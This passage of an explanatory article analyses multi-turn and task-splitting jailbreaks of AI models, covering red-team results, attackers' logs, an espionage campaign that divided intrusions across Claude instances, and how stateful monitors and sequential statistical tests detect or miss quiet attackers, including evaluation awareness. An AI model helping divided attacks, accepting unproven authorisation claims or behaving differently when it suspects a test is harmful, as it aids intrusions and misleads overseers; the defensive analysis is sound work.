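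Both experiments also tested the answering models without filters, so the success rates describe only one layer of safeguards. The attacks in both ended with the harmful request itself, and Li and colleagues classify the second experiment's method as one of six that can be detected from a single turn. A competent filter reading only the final question might have stopped many of the attacks that the table counts as successes.

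Another experiment compared attackers that differed in how much they could adapt, all limited to seven turns. The least adaptive followed one fixed plan. The next chose among several plans based on how well each was scoring, and the most adaptive was a language model that reasoned over the whole conversation.

| Answering model | Fixed plan | Choice among plans | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
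| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

The most flexible attacker did best against every model. Each more flexible attacker also had other advantages, such as a larger pool of plans, so adaptation may not explain all of the improvement. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash resisted best, though it still failed on almost half of the requests against the strongest attacker. It is also the only recent model in these experiments, as the others date from 2023 and 2024. Some newer models have the same weakness. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a Cisco study, found that multi-turn attacks were highly effective against every open-weight model it tested.

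### What developers find in their own tests

Developers can test much newer models, both with and without the surrounding safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two names, explains how the company simulates a slow attack. Policy experts write a description of a user, including the user's goals and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user over a whole conversation. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

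Anthropic ran these tests without its production filters, first on the model alone and then with the system prompt from its chat site, claude.ai. For two subjects, the results can be compared with those for single harmful or risky messages. The table gives the share of appropriate or harmless responses, with margins of error for the conversations.

| Subject | Single messages, model alone | Conversations, model alone | Conversations, with system prompt |
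|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

The extra chances to fail in a conversation are unlikely to explain the gap on their own. If each turn independently had a 99.3% chance of going well, a conversation would have to last about 73 turns before the chance that every turn went well fell to 60%. The simulated users also apply pressure that the single messages lack, and the two tests use different grading rules.

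The self-harm results are also only partly about misuse. Anthropic's reviewers noticed, for example, that the model sometimes implied that self-harm can bring relief, even while discouraging it, which is more a lapse in care than a successful attack. The child-safety results are more directly about misuse. In some of those conversations, the model accepted an academic or protective reason for the questions and gave specific information about grooming tactics. Anthropic thinks this would have helped offenders little, because literature written to protect children contains similar detail.

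The reviewers found two broader patterns that closely match how escalation works. The model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to speak as an extremist once the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. The patterns were not widespread, and the system prompt reduced them.

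Newer models have not steadily improved on these tests. Without a system prompt, five recent Claude models scored between 84% and 89% on the child-safety conversations, too close together to rank. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on conversations about surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, although the system prompt and production safeguards narrowed those gaps. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests and gave fewer failed and borderline responses in a new set of conversations about elections.

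Results on Anthropic's new test for influence operations, which are campaigns that manipulate public opinion by deception, depend heavily on where graders draw the line. The test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, in which simulated users gradually reveal their deceptive purpose. Many of the requests look like ordinary work, such as editing copy or sorting posts, and partial help towards a harmful result counts as harmful. In one kind of case, the model helped with the legitimate messaging for a social-media campaign but declined to write the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. A stricter grader might object to the help with messaging, while a more lenient one might praise the model for refusing the rest.

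With its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 was hard to exploit for cyberattacks. Anthropic tested it with an automated attacker that can call the model up to 400 times and, when blocked, return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. The persistent attacker in Li and colleagues' experiment was at a disadvantage because the model's refusals stayed in the conversation, and Anthropic's attacker avoids this. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. In a separate test, Gray Swan's automated attacker used chat to seek information for 100 harmful and 100 dual-use cybersecurity queries, and got useful information for none of the harmful queries and two of the dual-use ones.

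Human testers made more progress by not stating their goal. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, some of them in fresh conversations. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, but only with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. The safeguards blocked the request when testers stated the objective, but when they divided the task, no single message triggered the safeguards, as in Maya's case.

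Based on its own tests and those of outside testers, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". This comparison doesn't show how often long attacks still succeed against Astra. OpenAI also reports a 91.5% refusal rate for Astra on cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, but these rates cover the whole set of such tests and don't separate out long attacks.

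Developers' tests also depend on the model treating a simulated user like a real one. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the models that replaced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in November 2026. In an audit of Mythos 5.2's general behaviour, Anthropic judged that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gives little or no estimate of whether this makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The audit did not measure multi-turn misuse, but tests for such misuse also rely on simulated users. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its scores on those tests will overstate how well it resists a patient attacker in ordinary use.

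## Attacks divided among sessions and accounts

Maya asked her three questions in one conversation, so a filter that checked the whole session could have detected their combined purpose. She could instead have asked the family's assistant about Saturday evening from her own account, used her brother's account to ask about food, and asked a restaurant's booking assistant whether its large room was free. She would then have put the answers together herself, and no single company's log would have contained all three questions.

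If an attacker divides a task among sessions on one account, the provider has every piece and only needs to look at them together. If the attacker uses several accounts, the provider still has every piece but doesn't know that they belong to one person. If the attacker uses several providers, no single provider has them all. Only three of the 45 multi-turn methods that Li and colleagues catalogued divide a task among sessions, but criminals and spies already do it.

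### What attackers' own logs contain

Coding assistants save the user's prompts on the computer where they run. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the network company's threat-research group, published a study of such records from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The users had written malware, run frauds or hunted for vulnerabilities. They had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

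Some attackers split risky work across sessions and files so that no single request looked dangerous. The clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran whole intrusions unattended. Its operators gave more than a dozen agents one narrow job each, without giving any of them the full objective. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that a model had refused a request. It concluded that the operators had broken into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

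Many attackers simply claimed that they owned the target, or that the work was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay people who report flaws. The models often accepted these claims without proof. Talos found no sophisticated encoding, and it saw the same pattern on more than one model and platform.

The models sometimes refused, but often too late or inconsistently. One supplied the basic version of a tool for flooding websites with traffic before it objected. In another operator's sessions, the model asked for written authorisation before attacking one live website, but elsewhere accepted a brief claim of ownership.

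These attackers were careless enough to leave their logs in the open. More careful ones may use more encoding, divide their tasks more finely or run their own models. Talos gives no total for logs or attackers, so nobody can calculate a success rate from its findings. It also couldn't always tell a criminal from a professional tester, whom the model would have been right to help. The selection of careless attackers matters less for the finding about permission, because if they could get help just by claiming to be authorised, they didn't need a more sophisticated method. Cisco researcher Nick Biasini told Axios that companies should build their own guardrails instead of trusting those of the models. That advice may be sound, but Cisco has a commercial interest in it because it sells security products for AI systems.

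Anthropic has studied the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample has a different bias, because it includes only attackers Anthropic caught. Someone who secured their own machine and never attracted Anthropic's attention would appear in neither collection.

### How Anthropic noticed an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack divided among sessions. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group, which it considers Chinese and state-sponsored, using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group's software split each intrusion into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, such as scanning a network or testing a password. It gave these tasks to separate instances of Claude, tracked progress and combined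 the results across sessions. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", but does not say which signal it detected or how long the group had been active by then. Investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as they found them. Request volume is one plausible trigger. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and at the peak it made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. The attack was therefore divided but not slow, and a group that sent only a few requests a day would have been much harder to detect this way.

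OpenAI's *Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025) describes a smaller case, in which an operator used several ChatGPT accounts. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the operator asked for building blocks that also had harmless uses and probably assembled them elsewhere, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI saw the operator refining the same code across conversations. Some of the evidence came from a Telegram channel where the group had posted about its activities.

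Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the espionage group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. This is encouraging, but a well-divided attack would not show up in such a count.

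### A benchmark for defences with memory

A stateful defence keeps information from earlier requests and uses it to judge later ones. To test such defences, researchers need questions that protected models refuse and weak models cannot answer, because otherwise an attacker has no reason to divide the task. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that existing tests failed to meet one requirement or the other, so they built their own.

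They had GPT-4.1 rewrite public test questions on biology and cybersecurity into more harmful ones. They kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused it, and weaker open models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, which left 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. Another 15 questions cover cybersecurity. They relied on agreement among models instead of expert checking, so some of the answers could be wrong.

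The simulated attacker has a weak model without safety training and access to a strong, protected one. The weak model divides a question into harmless-looking parts, the strong model answers each part separately, and the weak model combines the answers. The attacker's gain, or uplift, is

uplift = r_attack − r_weak

where r_attack is the share of questions answered correctly with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model gets right alone. The table gives r_attack for the biology questions, using the researchers' improved method of dividing them.

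| Strong model | Direct question | Best of four jailbreaks | Divided question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Dividing the question made the biggest difference on GPT-5, which refused nearly all the original questions but answered 48% of the parts. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions anyway, ordinary jailbreaks worked better than dividing the question. The uplift is less alarming than the answer rates, because guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored around 30% when it divided the questions and answered the parts itself, and GPT-5's help added about 20 points.

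The researchers then measured how well detectors caught the attacks, using AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter that reads one prompt at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on divided questions. After training on examples of both, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on divided questions.

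Their stateful defence stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and has a language model judge them together. A version that stores only the latest prompts fails once the attacker has sent enough harmless ones to push the suspicious ones out. The benefit of memory depended heavily on which model was the judge. With Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users, but with the retrained Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

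Even the stateful defence raised mostly false alarms. In a test where one prompt in 1,000 was harmful and the threshold was set for 90% recall, only 14% of its flags were correct. The paper calls the other 86% a false-positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless users flagged.

Storing every session does not solve the problem either. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared a judge that sees one session at a time with one that reads every prompt from every session in order. Both lost about half their recall on attacks rewritten to be visible only across sessions, although the full log fitted easily into the second judge's context. A judge that received only the 50 highest-ranked fragments kept its recall. The benchmark has only 54 scenarios in each of its two sets, and every judge was a Claude model. Azarafrooz, who works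 for the company that released the benchmark, presents the results as a first look at the problem, not a ranking of products.

### What linking sessions requires

The per-user defence works only if the provider can tie a person's sessions to one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can switch accounts, but argue that opening new ones takes money and effort and that the switching may look abnormal. Providers can also link accounts by comparing payment details, network addresses and timing.

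These signals are less useful when the account belongs to someone else. Axios reports that some of the attackers in the Talos logs appeared to be using compromised company accounts and access tokens. In one case that Anthropic disrupted, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The attacker's requests are then mixed with those of a legitimate customer, and blocking the account cuts that customer off too. Legitimately shared accounts cause a similar problem, because harmless requests from different people can look like parts of one plan. Stricter identity checks would make throwaway accounts harder to get, but they would also take anonymity away from honest users and exclude people who lack the right documents.

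A provider cannot link sessions that it has deleted. Anthropic's 30-day retention period for its most capable models would cover a campaign like the one in 2025, but if an attacker waits longer than that between steps, reviewers may have only the latest piece. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts and replies once it has answered. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want such a contract. The provider could store a risk score instead of the text, but the score would still reveal something about what the customer asked, and it might not be enough to reconstruct a divided task.

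**Similarity search.** A monitor might still be able to link sessions from different accounts by their content. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for related requests across all users. An ordinary filter first scores how suspicious each request is. Another model converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of similar texts. The system then adds the request to the nearest cluster or starts a new one. When a cluster contains enough suspicious material from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to refuse the current request. The search is fast because it compares each request with clusters instead of with every stored conversation, and about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

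In the test attack, an open model, gpt-oss-120b, directed GPT-5.2 agents that each saw one part of a hacking exercise. The open model solved none of the hard exercises alone and 37–40% with the agents' help. The researchers hid these attacks in ordinary coding and web traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the linking monitor caught 81–87% of attacks at false-positive rates of 2.4–3.1%, while an ordinary monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the linking monitor caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary monitor 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

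If harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones a hundred to one, that false-positive rate means about three wrongly refused conversations for every two harmful ones in the traffic, and real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of attacks. The test also counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its requests, even though the attacker might already have useful answers by then. Six testers who spent two months attacking the monitor found that changing vocabulary could scatter an attack over several clusters. The researchers revised the design in response but do not claim to have solved the problem. Their method also reduces privacy, since it compares each customer's work with that of strangers and sometimes has a model read them side by side.

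Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that the content of requests alone cannot show which accounts are working together. Three accounts that each ask for one piece of a program may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who will join the pieces later. If the requests, times and account details are identical in both cases, any defence that relies on them must treat both cases the same way.

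The only way to stop the attacker is then to refuse some of the strangers. Suppose the attacker makes one attempt, and *d* harmless users ask for the piece of the task that the fewest other people want. If nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from theirs, and the defender is willing to refuse *B* of those harmless requests on average, the lowest achievable attack success rate is

ASR = max(0, 1 − B/d)

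With 20 such users, halving the attacker's chance of success means refusing ten of them.

The defender does better if harmless users return under familiar accounts while attackers arrive on new ones. In a simulation of this case, a rule that was stricter with new accounts stopped every attack and refused only 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same pieces. But 37% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could try twice, and 92% did with sixteen attempts.

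Sun and colleagues also tested practical defences on 91 programming tasks with malicious goals, mixed with up to 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. A defence could refuse at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. When these harmless requests were common, at least 99% of attacks on unfamiliar kinds of task succeeded at the first attempt against every defence within these limits, and all succeeded by the second. When they were scarce, one defence limited first-attempt success to 40%, but the success rate rose to 84% over five attempts.

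One of the defences, adapted from Brown and colleagues' monitor, stopped none of the attacks. The two studies disagree largely because they used different harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues used ordinary coding work, in which fragments of a hacking exercise stand out, while Sun and colleagues deliberately included people who wanted the same fragments for innocent reasons. Real traffic presumably contains both kinds, but there are no public data on the proportions because outsiders cannot see who combines the answers.

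**Sharing between companies.** A provider can search only its own logs, but attackers also use other providers' models. OpenAI confirmed that one actor it had disrupted was also using Claude, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI also banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to refine phishing software intended for a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

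The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, announced an information-sharing agreement among AI companies in March 2025. Its members can exchange jailbreaks, details of possible threat actors and technical indicators of an attack (*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). This helps a company recognise an attacker whom another has already identified. It does not help companies detect an unknown task split between them, which would require searching one another's customer conversations. The forum also has only six members, which do not include DeepSeek: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its director told a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026).

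Agreements between companies don't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching. One operator in the Talos logs abandoned a model that refused and finished the job with an uncensored one. Open-weight models also reduce what an attacker needs from a protected service. Brown and colleagues found that the open-weight Qwen3-235B scored 73% on the 2025 benchmark's biology questions, both alone and with GPT-5's help. An attacker with that model would have had no reason to send those questions to GPT-5 and leave a trace in OpenAI's logs.

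## Why weak evidence takes so long to add up

A monitor that sees every piece of a divided attack must still decide when the pieces add up to an attack. Suppose a safety filter either flags or passes each turn, and flags 5% of harmless turns. A single flag is then very weak evidence of an attack, but a long run of flags would be hard to dismiss as false alarms. Statisticians worked out in the 1940s and 1950s how to weigh evidence that arrives piece by piece, and their results show how long such a monitor has to wait before deciding.

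### How much one turn reveals

The standard measure of evidence is the log-likelihood ratio. It compares how probable an observation would be in an attack with how probable it would be in a harmless conversation:

evidence = ln(probability in an attack / probability in a harmless conversation)

A positive value is evidence of an attack, and a negative value is evidence against one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and each positive nat multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.7. If the turns are independent, the monitor can add up their values.

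Now take two attackers. The filter flags 50% of the turns of a conspicuous attacker and 10% of the turns of a quiet one.

For the conspicuous attacker, a flagged turn adds ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.30 nats of evidence and an unflagged turn adds ln(0.50/0.95) = −0.64 nats. Half the turns are flagged, so the average is 0.5 × 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.83 nats per turn.

For the quiet attacker, a flagged turn provides ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693 nats of evidence and an unflagged turn provides ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054 nats. The average is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 = 0.021 nats per turn. The filter still flags this attacker twice as often as a harmless user, but each turn provides, on average, only a fortieth as much evidence as a turn from the conspicuous attacker.

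### When to stop counting

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running total of the evidence. A monitor using this test raises an alarm if the total reaches an upper threshold, clears the conversation if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for another turn. The thresholds depend on two error rates that the designer chooses: α, the share of harmless conversations that raise an alarm, and β, the share of attacks that the test clears.

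upper threshold = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower threshold = ln(β / (1 − α))

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, the upper threshold is ln(0.9/0.001), or about 6.8 nats, and the lower one is ln(0.1/0.999), or about −2.3 nats. When the conversation is an attack, the test ends at the upper threshold 90% of the time and at the lower one 10% of the time, so the final total averages 0.9 × 6.80 − 0.1 × 2.30 = 5.89 nats. Dividing that total by the average evidence per turn gives the average number of turns the test takes. *Sequential probability ratio test*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, explains this formula.

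| | Conspicuous attacker | Quiet attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attack turns flagged | 50% | 10% |
| Average evidence per attack turn | 0.83 nats | 0.021 nats |
| Average turns to reach a verdict on an attack | about 7 | about 285 |
| Average turns to clear a harmless conversation | about 5 | about 137 |

The formula assumes that the total lands exactly on a threshold. In practice, a flag worth 2.3 nats often pushes the total well past the threshold, and an exact count for the conspicuous attacker gives eight or nine turns. The quiet attacker's steps are smaller, so the correction adds only a few per cent.

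Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates. To catch a quiet attacker sooner, a monitor therefore has to accept more errors or get more evidence from each turn.

A yes-or-no flag often discards evidence, because it treats a turn that barely crossed the filter's threshold the same as one far beyond it. Passing on the filter's numerical score would help, but even a good score can leave out much of the available evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the same theory to a different problem, spotting the word at which a model starts to make things up. Itkin estimated that a trained detector's inputs contained 4.5 times as much evidence as the detector used, which in theory makes the wait for detection 4.5 times as long.

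### Cutting the campaign short

If the quiet attacker divides 285 turns into sessions of ten, and the monitor restarts from zero each time, a session yields about 0.21 nats of evidence on average, against a threshold of 6.8. A session would reach the threshold only if the filter flagged all ten turns, which would give 6.93 nats. The chance of that is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Lowering the threshold to two flags in ten turns would catch 26% of the quiet attacker's sessions, but it would also set off an alarm in 9% of harmless ones. The conspicuous attacker gains much less from ten-turn sessions, because each one contains about 8.3 nats of evidence. The evidence from the quiet attacker's 29 sessions adds up only if the monitor can link the sessions and keep a running total.

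Wald's test is also poorly suited to continuous monitoring because it stops once it reaches a verdict, and an account may behave well for months and then turn hostile or change hands. Keeping a running total with no lower limit would not solve this, because twenty harmless turns would lower the total to about −9.9 nats. The conspicuous attacker could then take about 12 turns before the total returned to zero.

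Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, removes the credit by never letting the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + evidence from turn t)

The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold. E. S. Page proposed the rule in 1954, and Lorden in 1971 and Moustakides in 1986 established that it is optimal, as *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) relates. Optimal here means that, for a given average time between false alarms, it has the shortest worst-case average delay. When false alarms are rare, Lorden's approximation for that delay is

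delay ≈ ln γ / D

where γ is the average number of harmless turns between false alarms and D is the average evidence per attack turn. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to what the monitor must collect. That costs about 3 more turns against the conspicuous attacker and about 111 against the quiet one.

Current detectors rarely have the true probabilities, so they use estimates instead. The detector in *SafeDream* (2026), for instance, adds up a model's risk scores after subtracting the average for harmless conversations.

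CUSUM's performance depends on the evidence it receives. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ran a CUSUM monitor on 6,000 four-turn conversations in which an attacker divided a harmful request among the turns. The monitor flagged 12% of the 2,526 attacks that succeeded and 15% of the other conversations, which Pratap and colleagues count as false positives. Those other conversations seem to have been failed attacks, so we can infer little from the 15% about how the monitor would treat ordinary users. The low recall is consistent with their explanation that the individual turns carried almost no evidence, but the monitor also had only four turns in which to accumulate it, and half the runs used a scorer that only looked for keywords.

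### Why most alarms are false

The calculation so far covers one conversation, but a provider handles millions, nearly all of them harmless. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are attacks, and a monitor has the same 90% recall and 0.1% false-positive rate as before.

true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 9 alarms in 1,009, or 0.9%, are correct. Perfect recall would add one more true alarm. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would remove 900 false alarms, and about 8% of the remaining alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000 harmless conversations.

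Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) brought the argument into computer security. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20, a third of its alarms would be false if it also flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed attacks do.

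Axelsson took studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills to suggest that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts are false. Nobody had tested this on security staff at the time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores its alarms. However, Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists milder responses than a ban, including an audit, human review and a fallback. False alarms do far less damage if each one only switches a user to a weaker model for one answer.

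Wald's upper threshold of 6.8 nats means that an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 900. If the base rate puts those odds at 1 to 100,000, the alarm raises them to 900 to 100,000, which is again about 0.9%. For an alarm to mean that an attack is as likely as not, the threshold has to rise to ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats. With the same miss rate, that lengthens the average test from 7 turns to about 12 for the conspicuous attacker and from 285 to about 490 for the quiet one.

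These figures depend on what counts as one item. If errors are independent across turns, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per turn becomes about 2% per 20-turn conversation, so a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Similarly, Itkin shows that for documents of 120 words or word fragments, a 1% rate per document requires a rate of about 0.01% per word or fragment. The assumed share of attacks matters just as much. When one prompt in 1,000 was harmful, 14% of the flags from Brown and colleagues' per-user defence were correct, but that share of attacks is a hundred times the one assumed here.

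### What the simple model leaves out

Turns in a conversation are not independent. A student revising virology may ask ten questions on the subject, and a filter that flags the first will probably flag the rest for the same reason. In the test tuned to the conspicuous attacker, three flags in a row add up to 6.9 nats, which is enough to raise an alarm. If the filter's verdict stays the same throughout a topic and each topic lasts at least three turns, about 5% of harmless conversations would raise an alarm during their first topic, fifty times the intended rate.

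Repeated verdicts also slow detection. If the verdicts on the quiet attacker come in identical blocks of five, each block provides only as much evidence as a single verdict, so the 285 turns needed for detection become about 1,425. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, if the monitor calculates the likelihood ratio for the whole sequence, Wald's limits on the error rates still hold for dependent observations, but the formula for the average length does not.

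Dependence between turns can also help the defender. As with Maya's questions, the evidence may lie in how the turns fit together, which a monitor misses if it scores each turn separately and adds up the scores. The 285-turn limit therefore applies to monitors of that kind, and a detector that reads the whole conversation may need far fewer turns.

The evidence from each turn shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between the attacker's flag rate and that of ordinary users. If a quiet attacker adapts by lowering their flag rate from 10% to 7.5%, against 5% for ordinary users, the gap halves and the average test grows from 285 turns to more than 1,000, even when the designer retunes it for the new rate. The result is worse without retuning. Below a flag rate of about 7.2%, the score on a test designed for 10% drifts downwards on average, so the test tends to clear the attacker.

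*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an adversary who knows how many false alarms the defender will tolerate. In Lorden's formula, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, the average time between false alarms, because the attack looks the same however strict the monitor is. This adversary instead behaves more like normal traffic as γ grows, and can make the delay proportional to γ. The monitor then takes about as long to notice an attack as it does to raise a false alarm. Staying so close to normal may limit the damage the attacker does at each step, so the paper measures damage by combining the length of the delay with how far the behaviour departs from normal. For a language model, the equivalent would be asking harmless-looking questions that each bring the attacker only slightly nearer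 the goal.

The 5% baseline is an average over people and over time, so harmless users can exceed it. The test cannot distinguish a professional security tester whose turns the filter flags 10% of the time from the quiet attacker, and over a long enough record it would raise an alarm on about 90% of such testers. Raising the baseline to 10% for everyone would protect them, but it would also eliminate the evidence against the quiet attacker. A separate baseline for security testers helps only if attackers cannot pass themselves off as testers, and many of those in the Cisco Talos logs did.

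Xie points out that baselines also shift as the user population changes and providers update their models. Even a single conversation may lack a stable baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested alarms meant to detect a planned change during a long dialogue with a model. The dialogues that were supposed to stay steady deteriorated from the first turn. On one measure, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%, and on the other measures the alarms caught at most 11% of the planned changes within 33 turns. The experiment concerned the model's performance, not misuse, but a misuse monitor that learns what is normal from long conversations could have the same problem.

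### What a second look gains

A provider can send the alarms to a slower, more accurate reviewer, such as a larger model or a person. If the reviewer upholds 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, the original 9 true alarms fall to about 8 and the 1,000 false ones to about 10.

| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
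|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| With an independent reviewer | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| With a reviewer that repeats 10% of the monitor's false alarms | 8.1 | 109 | 7% |

The reviewer reads only 1,009 conversations in a million, so even if each reading costs 100 times as much as the monitor's check, the total cost rises by only about 10%. An alarm that the reviewer upholds provides another ln(0.90/0.01), or 4.5 nats, of evidence, as much as 218 more turns from the quiet attacker. However, adding the reviewer lowers recall from 90% to 81%.

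The last row shows that most of the benefit depends on the two stages being independent, as with any two layers. *Agentic Security* (2026) therefore warns against using the same model family for both stages with different prompts. For the second stage, it suggests another provider's model, another type of evidence, or a rule that checks something the first model cannot fake.

Anthropic runs classifiers in stages largely to save money. In one system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, a first classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a second classifier that is roughly three times as expensive. The first can flag exchanges freely because a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal. Running the pair costs about 43% as much as running the second classifier on everything. Human attackers found about nine serious vulnerabilities per million queries, the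 same rate as for an earlier single classifier, though these rates rest on only five and two discoveries.

The final version, which also uses the answering model's activations, needed a fortieth of the compute of the earlier single classifier and flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That rate is very low for the field, but it still means 500 flags per million exchanges. If only ten in a million exchanges were attacks, at least 98% of the flags would be false.

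Another arrangement sends only the uncertain cases to the second stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets two thresholds on a lightweight detector's score and passes anything between them to a language model, so the distance between the thresholds determines how often the language model runs. This can raise recall, because the second stage checks cases that the first would have let through, but it doesn't necessarily make alarms more reliable. In a test of jailbreak detection in *CT0* (2026), a fast filter had 88.9% recall and a 6.7% false-positive rate. Adding a second model for the uncertain cases raised recall to 94.4% and the false-positive rate to 14.8%. Lowering the fast filter's threshold instead gave 95.5% recall and a 16.2% false-positive rate, so the second model, which ran on about a third of the requests, offered very little improvement over changing the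 threshold.

With a threshold of 6.8 nats, the quiet attacker's ten-turn sessions would almost never reach a second stage. If the monitor instead passed on every session with two or more flags, it would send about 9% of harmless sessions for review, close to the share in Anthropic's system. It would also almost certainly send at least one of the attacker's 29 sessions. The reviewer would then have a few mildly suspicious turns to read, and could recognise the attack only if it could also open the other 28 sessions.

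## Detectors that read the whole conversation

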